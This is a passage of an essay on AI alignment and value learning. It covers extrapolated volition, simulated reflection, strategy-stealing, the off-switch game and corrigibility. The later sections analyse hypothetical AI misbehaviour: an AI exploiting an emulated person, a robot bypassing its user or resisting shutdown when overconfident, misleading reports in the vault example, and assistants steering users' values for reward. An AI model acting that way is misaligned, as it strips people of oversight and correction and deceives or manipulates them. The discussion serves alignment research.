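The number of examples made almost no difference. The models followed the value 31 per cent of the time with the fewest examples and 30 per cent with 20 or 40. We should expect this, because the examples contain no evidence about whether the patient cares about explanations or family medicine. Suppose a model starts with odds of 3 to 7 in favour of explanations. Both accounts predict every choice in the examples equally well, so each example multiplies the odds by 1, and after 40 examples the odds are still 3 to 7. The score therefore measures what the models assumed beforehand. Ashkinaze and colleagues similarly describe the benchmark as a test of biases that the models acquired in training.

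The low score is also not clearly a mistake. The models had to say which option the user would be more likely to choose, and somebody who has picked the formal assistant 40 times may well pick it again. Users could also care about both things, and the answer would then depend on how much they care about each, which the examples don't show either. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value isn't always reasonable. To say that a helper should follow it anyway, we need a normative assumption that isn't in the data, perhaps that people's moral commitments matter more to them than an assistant's manners. Most of us would accept that assumption.

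The result with explicit instructions is harder to excuse, because the models still mostly followed the feature even though the instructions supplied the assumption. They did well when told which values the options represented, so they apparently had trouble working out which value connected the user's choices. People might have some trouble with this too. In one of the human checks, participants predicted the choice correctly 91 per cent of the time, but they already knew the user's preferred value and weren't asked to discover it, and the value and the feature still led to the same prediction.

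### Human writing as a source of assumptions

I think a model could get the missing assumptions about much of daily life from what people write. Few novels or advice columns would make sense to a reader who thought that people hate cake and always choose what they hate. People also agree quite well about which preferences are deep. Ashkinaze and colleagues gave raters definitions and asked them to sort values from superficial preferences. When raters chose one or the other, they were correct about 70 per cent of the time, and about 90 per cent of the time for the preferences later used in the benchmark. With a language model, we may therefore not need to write down the minimal assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann hoped for.

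Someone still has to decide to trust the writing, which amounts to adopting a theory of error like the one Shah discussed. This theory has known weaknesses. People present themselves in a good light, and Peng and colleagues' twins seemed to exaggerate this, giving more socially acceptable answers than the people they imitated. A model that learns what people call mistakes will also learn to call some things mistakes out of politeness.

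The larger difficulty is that people disagree. Ashkinaze and colleagues separate disagreements in which nobody is at fault, such as whether an assistant should use first names, from disagreements in which each side thinks the other is wrong. In the first kind, a model can follow the preference of the person it serves. The second kind includes the disagreement over whether the woman should accept the scan that shortens her life and creates a copy, and the model's training data include both Parfit and his critics. The model could give the most common view, but that would depend on who has written most about the subject. It could predict her own view, but a good prediction would change with the wording of the question, as her real answers do. Or it could report that people disagree and set out the reasons on each side.

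The last of these seems best to me while she is alive to read the report. It would be honest, and she might find it useful. But a helper acting centuries after her death needs a decision, which a summary of the dispute doesn't provide.

Nobody has thought about some distant outcomes, so there is no dispute about them to summarise. A model will still produce an answer if asked. Binz and colleagues could compare Centaur's predictions for the magic-carpet experiment with what people did, and Peng and colleagues could make the same kind of comparison in their new studies. Nobody can do that for a woman's considered opinion of a way of life that doesn't exist yet. We could describe it to her and compare her reaction with the model's prediction, but that would only test how well the model predicts her response to our description.

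## Defining preferences by what a person would conclude after reflection

Her response to a description might be hasty, and she might change her mind a week later. A natural proposal is to define what she really wants as whatever she would judge best after long, well-informed thought. The helper would then have to work out what she would conclude, instead of sorting her past behaviour into wants and mistakes. That sounds more like a question that computing power can answer.

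*Indirect decision theory*, a page on Arbital, puts the idea in one line. The utility (here, the reward) of a possible world w is:

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection

An AI would then choose the action with the highest expected U. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach *indirect normativity*, because it specifies a way of finding the goal rather than the goal itself.

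### Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition

The best-known version is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which begins with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. Working out a person's volition means extrapolating from the person as he is to a version of him who knows more.

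Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should begin by acting on the extrapolated volition of humankind. He defined it by several conditions, most of which also make sense for one person.

- *Knew more*: Fred learns which box has the diamond.
- *Thought faster*: someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, and would find a much simpler way after another week's thought. This condition also covers thinking better, with more neurons or computing power.
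- *Were more the people we wished we were*: Fred decides to kill Steve and says that he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so killing Steve is not part of his volition.
- *Had grown up farther together*: the extrapolation includes what people would learn from one another, since nobody forms their views alone in a padded cell.
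- *Converges and coheres*: the AI acts where the extrapolated wishes agree, and leaves options open where they don't.
- *Extrapolated and interpreted as we wish*: people's own wishes determine which of their desires count, and the procedure can rewrite or replace itself.

Yudkowsky expected the results to vary in quality and suggested three rough measures. *Spread* is high when the extrapolation could come out in many ways. *Muddle* is high when a person's wishes contradict each other, as when he would complain whether or not he got a banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person today. Fred would accept box B at once, but he might find the wishes of a far more intelligent Fred incomprehensible.

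The greater the distance and spread, the less the AI should do based on an extrapolation, especially if it recommends bringing something about rather than preventing something. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. Yudkowsky thought this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop people destroying existing cheesecakes. If the extrapolation is too chaotic overall, the AI should call a programmer or shut down.

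Yudkowsky wrote that the AI does "something complicated" to get from Fred's brain to Fred's volition. He regarded his definition as an *initial dynamic*, a starting procedure good enough to find out what procedure people would prefer. It needn't be perfect, but it has to exist, because "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." He accepted that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard, and said he didn't mind as long as we ended up somewhere nice to live. A helper trying to find out what one woman wants can't dismiss the difference, because the final procedures may give different answers about what she wants.

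### Turning reflection into a program

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) made the complicated step precise. As far as Christiano knew, the result was the first exact specification of a goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he didn't consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

The plan starts with an emulation, a program that behaves exactly as a particular person would. The emulated person lives in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources and all the time she needs, and thinks about what is worth wanting. She eventually produces a score, which she can base on whatever she has decided matters, and the AI outside tries to make it as high as possible.

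Unlimited computation helps a great deal here. A thousand years of reading and conversation is a sequence of observations, so the woman's complete policy already specifies the verdict she would reach at the end. Even an AI with ordinary computing power could pursue the goal without running the emulation, if it could reason about what she would probably conclude. We reason this way when we predict that Fred will want box B.

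The AI can exploit this plan if the emulated person thinks about the AI. It gets a high score if she settles on a goal that is easy to satisfy, so it has a reason to influence her. If she studies what the AI would do under various definitions, its behaviour helps shape her decision. The simplest remedy is for her to avoid receiving anything from the AI or running a copy of it until she is sure that she can do so safely.

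In 2015 Christiano suggested that a helper could also correct errors in the deliberation as they happen. Suppose that in the 300th year the woman adds up the people a sea wall would save and forgets to carry a one. She wants the right total, so the helper can correct the mistake without knowing anything about her views on the distant future. Many mistakes in thinking go against an immediate aim like this, and learning such aims is called narrow value learning. Christiano intended this to supplement other help, such as more time, a large community of advisers and automated tools.

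When an AI helps a person reflect, mistakes in her sums are easy to identify, but if she stops reading an argument because it upsets her, the AI has to decide whether she has made an error or exercised a preference. The AI could also improve her arithmetic and climate forecasts long before her moral philosophy, where nobody knows how to recognise a correct answer.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) includes a version that uses a chain of future selves. Today, the woman only has to say which of her possible selves tomorrow she would trust to judge the year 2500 better than she can now, perhaps one who is safe and rested and has talked it over with friends. That self chooses a successor in the same way, and a much later self evaluates the outcome. Each step is short in Yudkowsky's sense, so she can understand what she is agreeing to.

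Short steps can still lead far off course. If each handover has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong, and nobody repairs the damage, the chance that 10,000 handovers all go right is about 1 in 22,000. The person also needs honest information about the selves she is choosing between. Christiano and colleagues illustrate why this is hard to get with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The camera may show the diamond in place after a robber has taken it and tampered with the picture. An AI trained to answer questions about the vault might learn to report what its own model implies has happened, or what a person watching the video would believe. Both ways of reporting give the same answers in every case that people can check, so training on those cases may produce either.

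In the same way, a future self who looks contented on camera might be drugged. An honest AI would tell the woman about the drug. It could also tell her that tomorrow's self has joined a strict religious order and found peace there, but she would still have to decide whether that self had become wiser.

### The settings of the simulation

Before running a simulated reflection, someone has to choose how to set it up, including which version of the person goes in. The woman valued a life saved now at 40 future lives on Monday and 50 on Thursday, and she may have cared about quite different things at 20. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a modern computer scientist who wonders whether a large random pattern in a mathematical game would eventually die out. Enough education might give the hunter the scientist's interests, and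 he would then get a future designed around concerns he doesn't have now. Yudkowsky's Fred is also a hunter-gatherer, and Yudkowsky thought different courses of study would produce different Freds, who would probably write different AIs.

The result also depends on which changes of character the definition permits. Taking away Fred's hatred seems like a favour to him because he disapproves of hatred. But a soldier may be ashamed of pitying the enemy and wish he were harder. The condition about being more the people we wished we were would remove his pity for the same reason it removed Fred's hatred. Most of us would want to keep the pity, but the soldier doesn't share that judgement.

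If we define a person's preferences by what she would conclude after reflection, someone has to decide when the reflection ends. Christiano proposed letting it continue until we expect it to have converged adequately. With unlimited computation, we could check whether it converges. A deterministic simulation with finite memory and no new input must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on, so we could find out whether her verdict becomes constant or cycles forever. If it cycles, we have to pick a moment to stop. If it becomes constant, she may have understood the question, or she may have become too set in her ways to think of anything new, and we couldn't tell which from her verdicts.

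If several simulated versions disagree, we need a way to combine their preferences. Suppose 60 versions of the woman mildly prefer the clinics and 40 strongly prefer the 500-year trust. The clinics would win a majority vote, but if a strong preference counts three times as much as a mild one, the trust wins by 120 to 60. Yudkowsky wanted strong, unmuddled wishes to be able to outweigh the muddled wishes of a larger number. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he described combining all the states of mind that human reflection might settle into and acting on what has the most coherent support among them. Many different formulas could fit that description.

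Voting can even undo the reflection. Suppose three versions of the woman spend a century thinking about her circular answers on the clinics, the sea wall and the trust, and each repairs the circle by giving up a different answer. Their orders of preference are then:

- clinics, trust, sea wall
- sea wall, clinics, trust
- trust, sea wall, clinics

If the three versions of her vote on two plans at a time, the sea wall beats the clinics, the trust beats the sea wall, and the clinics beat the trust, each by two to one. Each version's preferences are consistent, but their votes produce the same circle she started with.

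### The same arguments in two orders

The easiest choice to overlook is the order in which the person learns things. Suppose the woman is undecided between the clinics and the trust, and two arguments are relevant.

The argument from time is that if it makes no difference whether a stranger lives in the next town or on another continent, it should make no difference whether she lives in this century or another. The argument from ties is that people owe the most to those who live alongside them, who can ask for help and hold them accountable if they refuse.

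If she hears the argument from time first, she adopts impartiality. When she then hears about ties, she feels their pull, but it seems to her like the favouritism she has just learned to distrust. If she hears about ties first, she concludes that duties come from relationships. The argument from time then seems to her to show only that strangers in 2500 matter as much as strangers in 2600.

We can model this with a score that is positive when she favours the trust and negative when she favours the clinics. An argument moves the score two points, or only one if it goes against her current view.

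| Order | After one argument | After both | After hearing both again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, then ties | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| Ties, then time | −2 | −1 | −2 |

In both rows, she is the same person, follows the same rule and hears each argument equally often. Going over the arguments again, even in reverse order, makes her more certain of the view she already has. More reflection therefore makes the two versions of her disagree more strongly. Real people may be less stubborn, though professional philosophers' judgements also depended on the order in which they read moral cases.

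This is hard to correct as a bias. A reasoner who follows the rules of probability reaches the same conclusion from the same evidence in any order, but to follow them she must already know how strongly each argument supports each conclusion, which is part of what she is trying to work out. If we always count every argument as two points, she ends at zero, as undecided as when she began.

Running every order doesn't settle what she prefers either. A helper with unlimited computation could run all 3,628,800 possible orders of ten arguments and report that 58 per cent end with the trust. To treat that as her preference, it would have to assume that all orders deserve equal weight, including those in which she reads the replies before the arguments they reply to. It would also have to decide what counts as one argument, since splitting an argument in two changes the percentage.

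It seems fair to tell her that her view depends on the order in which she heard the arguments. She might then trust both conclusions less, or she might say she was lucky to hear the better argument first.

### Carlsmith and the galaxy-sized self

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this approach idealizing subjectivism. It holds that something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it after some kind of idealisation. Those attitudes make the thing valuable for her, rather than detecting value it already had. Carlsmith had long regarded the view as something like his best guess about what makes things valuable, but *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) explains why he came to think that it can't provide the authority people want from it.

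If a person's preferences are defined as what she would conclude after reflection, we lose the usual ways of checking whether a reflection procedure is good. An ideal judge of the time is one who gets the time right, but here there is no independent right answer. We also can't just require the procedure to preserve her values. That would work for a robot with the goal "maximize paperclips" stored in a separate slot, because we could make the robot smarter without changing the slot. But a person has a tangle of feelings, habits and beliefs, and under this definition her values are whatever the procedure produces.

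Some corrections are still easy. Carlsmith imagines Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know it is an unconscious robot. Once Alfred knows, he will stop caring about its happiness, and nobody would say we had changed his values. But when people hold conflicting principles or wish they had different desires, the procedure has to choose which of their principles and desires to follow.

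Such definitions usually require the person to have full information. No human brain could hold all the relevant facts, so Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that compute something for which the present Joe has no concept. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness but probably not conscious, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He may have seen something precious that Joe can't see, or he may have become alien. Carlsmith doubts that there is an answer as to which.

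He raises the same doubt with a hypothetical novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists. It contains no false statements or errors of logic, and you know that if you read it, you would become an egoist and be glad of it. You could call the novel brainwashing or a revelation. An orator who could convince you of anything probably shouldn't persuade you, so one test is whether the method of persuasion would have worked with any message. But people also become attached to whatever town they grow up in, and few regard that as brainwashing. In any case, the novel passes the test, because its effect depends on its content.

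Carlsmith considers three possible sources for the right idealisation procedure. It might be the same for everybody, whatever their attitudes, but then we need a reason why it has authority over someone who rejects it. It might come from the person's actual attitudes, but these are confused and may contain the mistakes that idealisation was supposed to fix. Or it might come from her idealised attitudes, but this is circular, because we need a procedure to find out what they are. He concludes that some hypothetical selves can have authority for a person, but only if she chooses to treat them as authorities. At some point she has to decide what to care about, and more prediction of her future self cannot replace that decision.

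Critics of indirect normativity have made a related point. We can already foresee that the people in a simulated reflection might bully one another into agreement or become twisted by centuries in an artificial world. If these would be failures, we are judging the reflection by a standard other than its own conclusion, so that conclusion can't be the definition of what we want. A defender can improve the definition by adding precautions against every failure we think of, but she would be relying on her present judgement to choose them.

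Yudkowsky discussed a check of this kind, a "Last Judge" who looks at the extrapolated outcome and can only approve or reject it. He worried that this would let the past veto the future, since even most abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge who rejects whatever shocks her would keep the future close to her present views, but if she has learned not to trust her shock, she has little basis for a decision.

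### Letting the person choose how to reflect

If the difficulty is choosing a procedure for reflection, a system might learn that choice from the person too. A researcher attributed this idea to Stuart Russell after discussing it with him once, but acknowledged that they might have misunderstood him. On this view, people have preferences about how to deliberate, so a system that uses inverse reinforcement learning should learn those preferences and then carry out the deliberation, rather than try to infer a person's views on population ethics directly.

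One advantage of this is that the woman makes up her mind about something every day, though she has never chosen between populations in the year 2500. She sleeps on large decisions, asks a friend who tends to disagree with her, and doesn't answer letters when she is angry. She also learns from the results of her decisions. A helper could be fairly confident that she doesn't want to reflect while drunk or surrounded by people who lie to her, which rules out many bad procedures.

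Behaviour also underdetermines these preferences. Suppose she avoids polemical books. She may think they mislead her, or she may be afraid of finding out she is wrong. In the first case, the helper should leave Carlsmith's novel out of her reflection, and in the second it should probably include the novel. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to this choice as to any other.

The helper could ask what she would say about the novel after reflection, but it would need a procedure for that reflection. Let F(D) be the procedure that she would choose after reflecting by procedure D. The helper can start with some D, find F(D), then F(F(D)), and continue until it reaches a procedure that she would choose again after reflecting by it. With unlimited computation, it could find all such procedures, but there may be several. She may conclude after a century of reading philosophy that reading philosophy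 is the best way to think about values, but conclude after a century of prayer and conversation with the elders of a church that prayer and conversation are best. The procedure the helper reaches would then depend on which one it started with.

Every inquiry faces this regress, because it starts with methods that nobody has yet justified. People did science before they had a theory of scientific method. But bad scientific methods tend to produce predictions that fail, whatever their users think of them, while people who use a bad method to reflect on their values may never see a result that they would recognise as a failure.

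Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, suggests using people's preferences about how others should model them. In *New year, new research agenda post*, he describes a smoker whose behaviour is easy to predict by assuming he wants cigarettes, but who wants this modelled as an addiction and not as one of his true preferences. Steiner sketches a system that generates a huge variety of models of the world, each with some claim about what people value, and scores them by a set of starting rules. The system then looks at what the best models imply about how people want to be modelled, adjusts the rules slightly to fit, and repeats.

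Repetition alone doesn't remove the influence of the starting rules. Suppose they give some weight to what the smoker says about his habit and the rest to what he does. If his words have more than half the weight, the system concludes that he wants it to treat smoking as an addiction, so it gives his words more weight in the next round. If they have less than half, it concludes that he likes smoking and complains about it to be polite, and it gives his words less weight. The first system will eventually take away his cigarettes and the second will buy him more, even though each follows what it inferred about how he wants to be modelled.

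Steiner doesn't claim to have avoided this. His list of unsolved problems includes how to choose the starting rules and which apparent preferences to label as biases before the process begins. He is still optimistic, partly because AI designers can change a question that turns out to be impossible, which philosophers can't always do. His optimism seems reasonable in the smoker's case, since we could ask the smoker what he meant and see whether he is grateful a year after quitting.

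### Whether reflection would converge

These choices would matter much less if every reasonable way of reflecting led to the same conclusions. The history of slavery offers some encouragement, since people once disagreed about it and almost everyone who thinks about it now concludes that it is wrong. But people today also share schools, books and laws, and we can't tell how much they would still agree if they had grown up with different ones.

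*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, asks whether future decision-makers would converge on aiming for the best future. The previous essay in the series argued that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value. Such a future could still be likely if people aimed for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed for flight. To aim for the best future, people would have to agree widely, be right, and be motivated to act on their conclusions. The collected series, Forethought's *Better Futures*, includes an argument against expecting this, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think a near-best future is very unlikely by default.

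Whether reflections that begin in different places would reach the same conclusions depends largely on whether there are moral facts that hold whatever anybody thinks. If there are, and careful thinkers can discover them, the reflections might converge, much as chemists in different countries arrived at the same list of elements. Even then, someone might discover the facts and not care, and a person's reflection would only be evidence about what is good rather than its definition. If there are no such facts, the reflections can agree only because the minds that carry them out are alike. Human minds are fairly alike in ordinary conditions, but that is little evidence that minds the size of galaxies would be.

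Yudkowsky wrote that if there were a moral argument that every open-minded person had to accept, the extrapolation would find it. He didn't expect there to be one, and thought people would have to settle moral questions by making decisions.

A comment under *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* gives a more social reason for doubt. People's basic norms seem to determine only a small part of their moral views, and competition for status much of the rest. Some of that competition rewards people for refusing to reconsider. Someone who wants to freeze her views may be trying to protect them from manipulation or to keep her position among her friends. A system that respects her wishes about reflection would have to let her freeze them in either case, or else disregard the wish when it comes from one of these motives.

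Moorhouse and MacAskill ask about many people, and one person's possible reflections should agree more often than those of different people. A helper with unlimited computation could simulate millions of her reflections and check how often they agree. Probably nearly all would conclude that she doesn't want people tortured and would like the bypass signposted correctly. If they also agreed about the clinics and the trust, the helper would have a strong reason to act, whichever reflection procedure was right. But the example with two arguments shows that they might not agree, even if they differ only in which argument she reads first.

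Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether groups whose moral views don't converge could compromise and trade. The woman's disagreeing selves might similarly accept giving half the fund to the clinics and half to the trust. If they disagreed about whether to aim for a small, flourishing population or a vast one with poor lives, they might even agree to a planet for each. But a version of her who thinks a vast population of poor lives is bad will object to it on the other planet too.

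## Acting well without knowing preferences over distant outcomes

The woman's selves disagree about what to do with the fund, but whichever plan she ends up favouring, she will want to have understood the question, to have the fund intact when she decides, and to have the helper do as she asks. A helper could act on these wishes now, without first working out whether she prefers the clinics or the trust.

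Christiano's defence of narrow value learning starts from people's clear instrumental goals, meaning things they want mainly as a means to other things. His examples were remaining in effective control of the AI systems they use, acquiring resources and influence, and better understanding the world and what they want. An AI could use all its ingenuity to pursue such goals. It wouldn't have to resolve people's conflicting intuitions about distant lives, because they would do that themselves, and it could keep asking them questions as conditions changed. Christiano also thought that people with capable assistants might form and carry out very sophisticated plans of their own, so help with immediate aims would then be enough.

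He conceded that it might not be. A sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than a person, and people will eventually want to use them. It isn't obvious how the helper could make such a plan for the woman if it doesn't know what she wants in 500 years.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

In 2019 Christiano discussed an assumption that would fill this gap. He named it after a proof about games in which an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that guaranteed a win. The first player could make any move and then follow that strategy as if she were the second player, which would guarantee her a win too. The two players can't both win, so the second player has no such strategy.

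The *strategy-stealing assumption* applies this idea loosely to the future. Suppose a rival AI has the goal of filling the galaxy with machines, and calculates that it should spend the first century buying land and building power stations. A helper that doesn't know what its user wants from the galaxy can do the same, and keep the land and power stations for her until she decides. If this works in general, people who start with nine-tenths of the world's resources should still have about nine-tenths when they have decided what they want. Christiano thought that even a helper that understood nothing about its user could look for a plan useful for many different long-term goals.

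Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI alignment for many years, objected that the rival plans for a definite goal rather than trying to acquire influence, so a helper without such a goal can't simply use the same procedure. Christiano replied that the assumption is about this difference, and that it holds if good plans for a long-term goal can be translated into plans for gaining flexible influence. He wanted to find out where the translation fails.

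It could fail in several ways. Developers can more easily train an AI to pursue a goal when success is easy to check, so an AI that maximises profit may be easier to build than one that helps people flourish. Groups can also coordinate more easily around simple goals, and a group willing to destroy what others value can threaten them. The failure that matters most for undecided people is that some goals don't require anyone to survive. The rival AI can build its mirrored machines after a war that kills everybody. The woman's helper is holding resources for people who haven't finished thinking, so it has to spend money on keeping them alive, while the rival can spend that money on growth.

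Gaining influence can also destroy what a person would have wanted. If the woman eventually decides that wild places matter most, she will wish her helper hadn't covered them with power stations on her behalf. Money and knowledge probably serve almost any later preference, but the things people do to get them are more likely to conflict with what a person later wants.

### When waiting is worth the cost

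Suppose the helper can bring about one of two futures, and each is equally likely to be the one the woman would prefer. The right one is worth 100 to her and the wrong one is worth 0. If the helper commits now, the expected value is 50.

If it waits while she reflects, the delay costs a tenth of the value, so the right future is worth only 90. Let q be the chance that she finds the answer. If she doesn't, the helper has to guess, and a guess is then worth 45 on average. The value of waiting is therefore

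90q + 45(1 − q) = 45 + 45q

This is more than 50 when q is greater than 1/9. Waiting is better even if she will probably learn nothing, because a right answer is worth nearly twice as much as a guess. If the delay reduces the value by a fraction c, q must be greater than c/(1 − c) for waiting to be better.

| Share of the value lost by waiting | Chance of finding the answer that makes waiting worthwhile |
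|---|---|
| 1% | More than about 1% |
| 10% | More than about 11% |
| 25% | More than about 33% |
| 50% | Waiting never wins |

So far, reflection has at worst left her undecided, but it might also convince her of the wrong answer. If waiting loses a tenth of the value, it is better than committing now only when her chance of finding the right answer exceeds her chance of settling on the wrong one by more than 1/9. If those chances are 30 and 20 per cent, waiting is worth 49.5, compared with 50 for committing now, so the helper shouldn't wait.

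The calculation also assumes that one future is already right for her, whatever she comes to believe. If we instead count whichever future she settles on as the right one, waiting is worth 90 as long as she reaches any verdict, even one a persuasive orator talked her into. We would still need an account of good reflection to know what q is.

Some choices can't be postponed without losing an option. Suppose the clinics would treat an epidemic that will be over within a year, while the 500-year trust could start next year with almost no loss. If each plan is equally likely to be the right one, choosing either today is worth 50. After a year of reflection the clinics are worthless, so waiting is also worth at most 50, all of it from the cases in which she prefers the trust. A helper that waits has in effect chosen the trust, although it may describe itself as keeping her options open.

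### Why an uncertain assistant defers

While the woman reflects, the helper needs a reason to let her stop it. An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, even if nobody made it want to survive. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." To address this, Russell and three colleagues proposed giving the AI the goal of doing what the person wants, while leaving it unsure what that is.

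*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot with three options. It can act immediately, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to approve it or press the off switch.

Suppose the helper wants to move the fund into the 500-year trust. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the move is worth 60 points to the woman and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −40. Acting immediately is worth 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 40 = 30. If she always knows whether the move would be good for her, proposing it is worth 0.7 × 60 = 42, because she'll stop it whenever it would have hurt her. The helper therefore gains 12 points by letting her decide.

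Theorem 1 states this generally. If the person always decides rationally, the robot never does better by bypassing her, and it does strictly worse if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Deferring helps because the robot can learn something about what she wants from her decision, so it would gain nothing by leaving the switch connected if lightning operated it.

The robot's incentive to defer shrinks as it becomes more certain of the person's preferences. Once it is fully certain, it will defer only if the person never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a machine should sometimes behave this way. For example, a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool has a fairly good estimate of what it is supposed to do, and it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

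The woman sometimes makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether by blocking a good move or approving a bad one, proposing the move is worth 42 − 54e. This is more than the 30 from acting without asking only if e is below about 22 per cent. Suppose she is wrong 5 per cent of the time, but the helper's error model uses 30 per cent. Proposing the move is actually worth 39.3, but the helper calculates 25.8 and acts without asking.

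The error could easily go this way for distant outcomes. An error model that works well for lunches and pensions may include the assumption that people give too little weight to the future. If the woman refuses to lock the money away for 500 years, a helper with this model would treat her refusal as further evidence of the bias, and she would lose her veto on the question about which the helper has the least evidence.

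Other results also suggest that deference depends heavily on such assumptions. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person communicates her preferences and the robot estimates them with a machine-learning model. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables its off switch. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences, and even then it may not. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an assistant that is learning what someone wants would always obey her request to shut down. Two of them are that she never asks for a shutdown needlessly and that the assistant knows what she has observed. Both can fail in practice, because people sometimes press the wrong button and see things their assistants miss.

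Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes cases in which an assistant loses its incentive to obey because the programmers made a mistake in the set of reward functions it considers. If the true reward function isn't in that set, the assistant can become confident of a wrong one and no longer treat a command to stop as new information. Carey argues that we should look for systems whose obedience depends on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that engineers have verified.

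*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a similar approach. A *corrigible* system, roughly, lets people correct it or shut it down and doesn't deceive them to prevent this. The paper proves that no single reward function can secure all the usual requirements for corrigibility across a class of situations that includes a shutdown action and one that lets the system rewrite its own rewards. It instead proposes several reward functions in strict order of priority, so the system considers its task only after it has satisfied the safety requirements. A helper built this way wouldn't weigh her refusal against its estimate of what the trust is worth to her, but its designers would have to specify in advance what it means to obey her.

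### What counts as staying in control

Dai's main objection to Christiano's approach was that a helper that respects the woman's short-term wishes will also respect her bad ideas, so it may lose to a rival AI that doesn't defer to anyone's wishes. Christiano replied that by a short-term preference he meant something more like a wish to make money and remain in control of her company, or to gain influence that she could use for whatever she wanted. He didn't mean an instruction to start a car company because she had heard they were profitable.

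Dai pointed out that this is much broader than booking an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected that Christiano was using a narrow meaning to argue that such systems are safe and a broad one to argue that they can compete. Christiano answered that he had intended narrow value learning as a step in training. The final system would learn from a more capable AI overseer, which would be as good as any rival at identifying which resources were worth having.

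This lets the helper pursue strategies that the woman couldn't have devised, but it also makes it harder to tell whether she is in control. Suppose the fund now owns a company with 10,000 AI managers. She holds all the shares and approves every large decision, but each decision would take her a month to understand, so she signs whatever the managers recommend. She may be in control the way a patient who trusts a good surgeon is, or her approval may have become a formality.

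Christiano accepted that users often can't tell whether they are in control, so "control" has to mean what they would count as control on reflection. Dai noticed that under this definition, an AI would resist the woman's physical attempt to shut it down if it believed, rightly or wrongly, that she would on reflection want it to keep running. Christiano had already argued that a well-calibrated AI with a good understanding of people should be right on average if it ever decided to resist. But being right on average is little comfort if one wrong decision leaves her unable to correct later ones.

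So the narrow approach still depends on what people would conclude after reflection, but it replaces a very hard version of that question with an easier one. People disagree about how many people should exist in the year 2500, but almost everyone agrees that you aren't in control of an assistant that lies to you or drugs you. A helper could act on this agreement for a long time.

The agreement ends in the same unfamiliar conditions that made preferences hard to infer. After the scan, two people remember setting up the fund and know its password. If one asks for the clinics and the other for the trust, an instruction to keep "her" in control doesn't determine whom to obey. After she dies, there is no one to obey unless she has named a successor, who will have preferences of his own. Ambitious value learning was meant to handle this case.

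### Values that change during the wait

Even if the woman lives and stays in charge, she may not want the same things when the wait is over. People who are still making up their minds can be persuaded, which favours the values that are easiest to argue for. The helper may also have a reason to change what she wants.

Suppose an assistant's reward depends on what its user asks for, and it earns more for planning a holiday than for working on a 500-year trust. If it tries to maximize its total reward, it will do better by persuading her to think about holidays. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* and suggest that the assistant should rank two outcomes only when the user's requests are the same in both. It would then have no preference between a life full of holiday requests and one full of requests about the trust, so it would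 plan each task well but have no reason to steer her towards holidays. They admit that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale.

That would deal with one motive for manipulation, but people's values also change without any manipulator. Someone may practise an art in order to appreciate it better, or grow used to an oppressive life and stop wanting anything else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish these changes from learning, because the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. A helper that serves only a person's current preferences may shift them in bad ways as a side effect. To protect the person from illegitimate changes while allowing legitimate ones, the helper has to tell them apart, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it isn't obvious how.

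Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Full-Stack Alignment* of "value collapse", in which people who rely on an assistant drift from caring about many things to caring about a few that are easy to optimise. Suppose the woman reflects for 20 years with an assistant that reports progress in lives saved per dollar. She may end up caring about little else, and would then be satisfied with a future she would once have found bleak.

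### Norms and reasons instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences are the wrong thing to aim for. People build their preferences from values and reasons, which a system misses if it records only how people rank outcomes. They accept reward functions for tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people will trade quality against cost or time against comfort. For anything broader, they think an AI should follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected should agree on. They argue that much current training already works this way. When a company asks people which of two answers follows the instructions better, it learns how they apply a standard rather than what they want from life.

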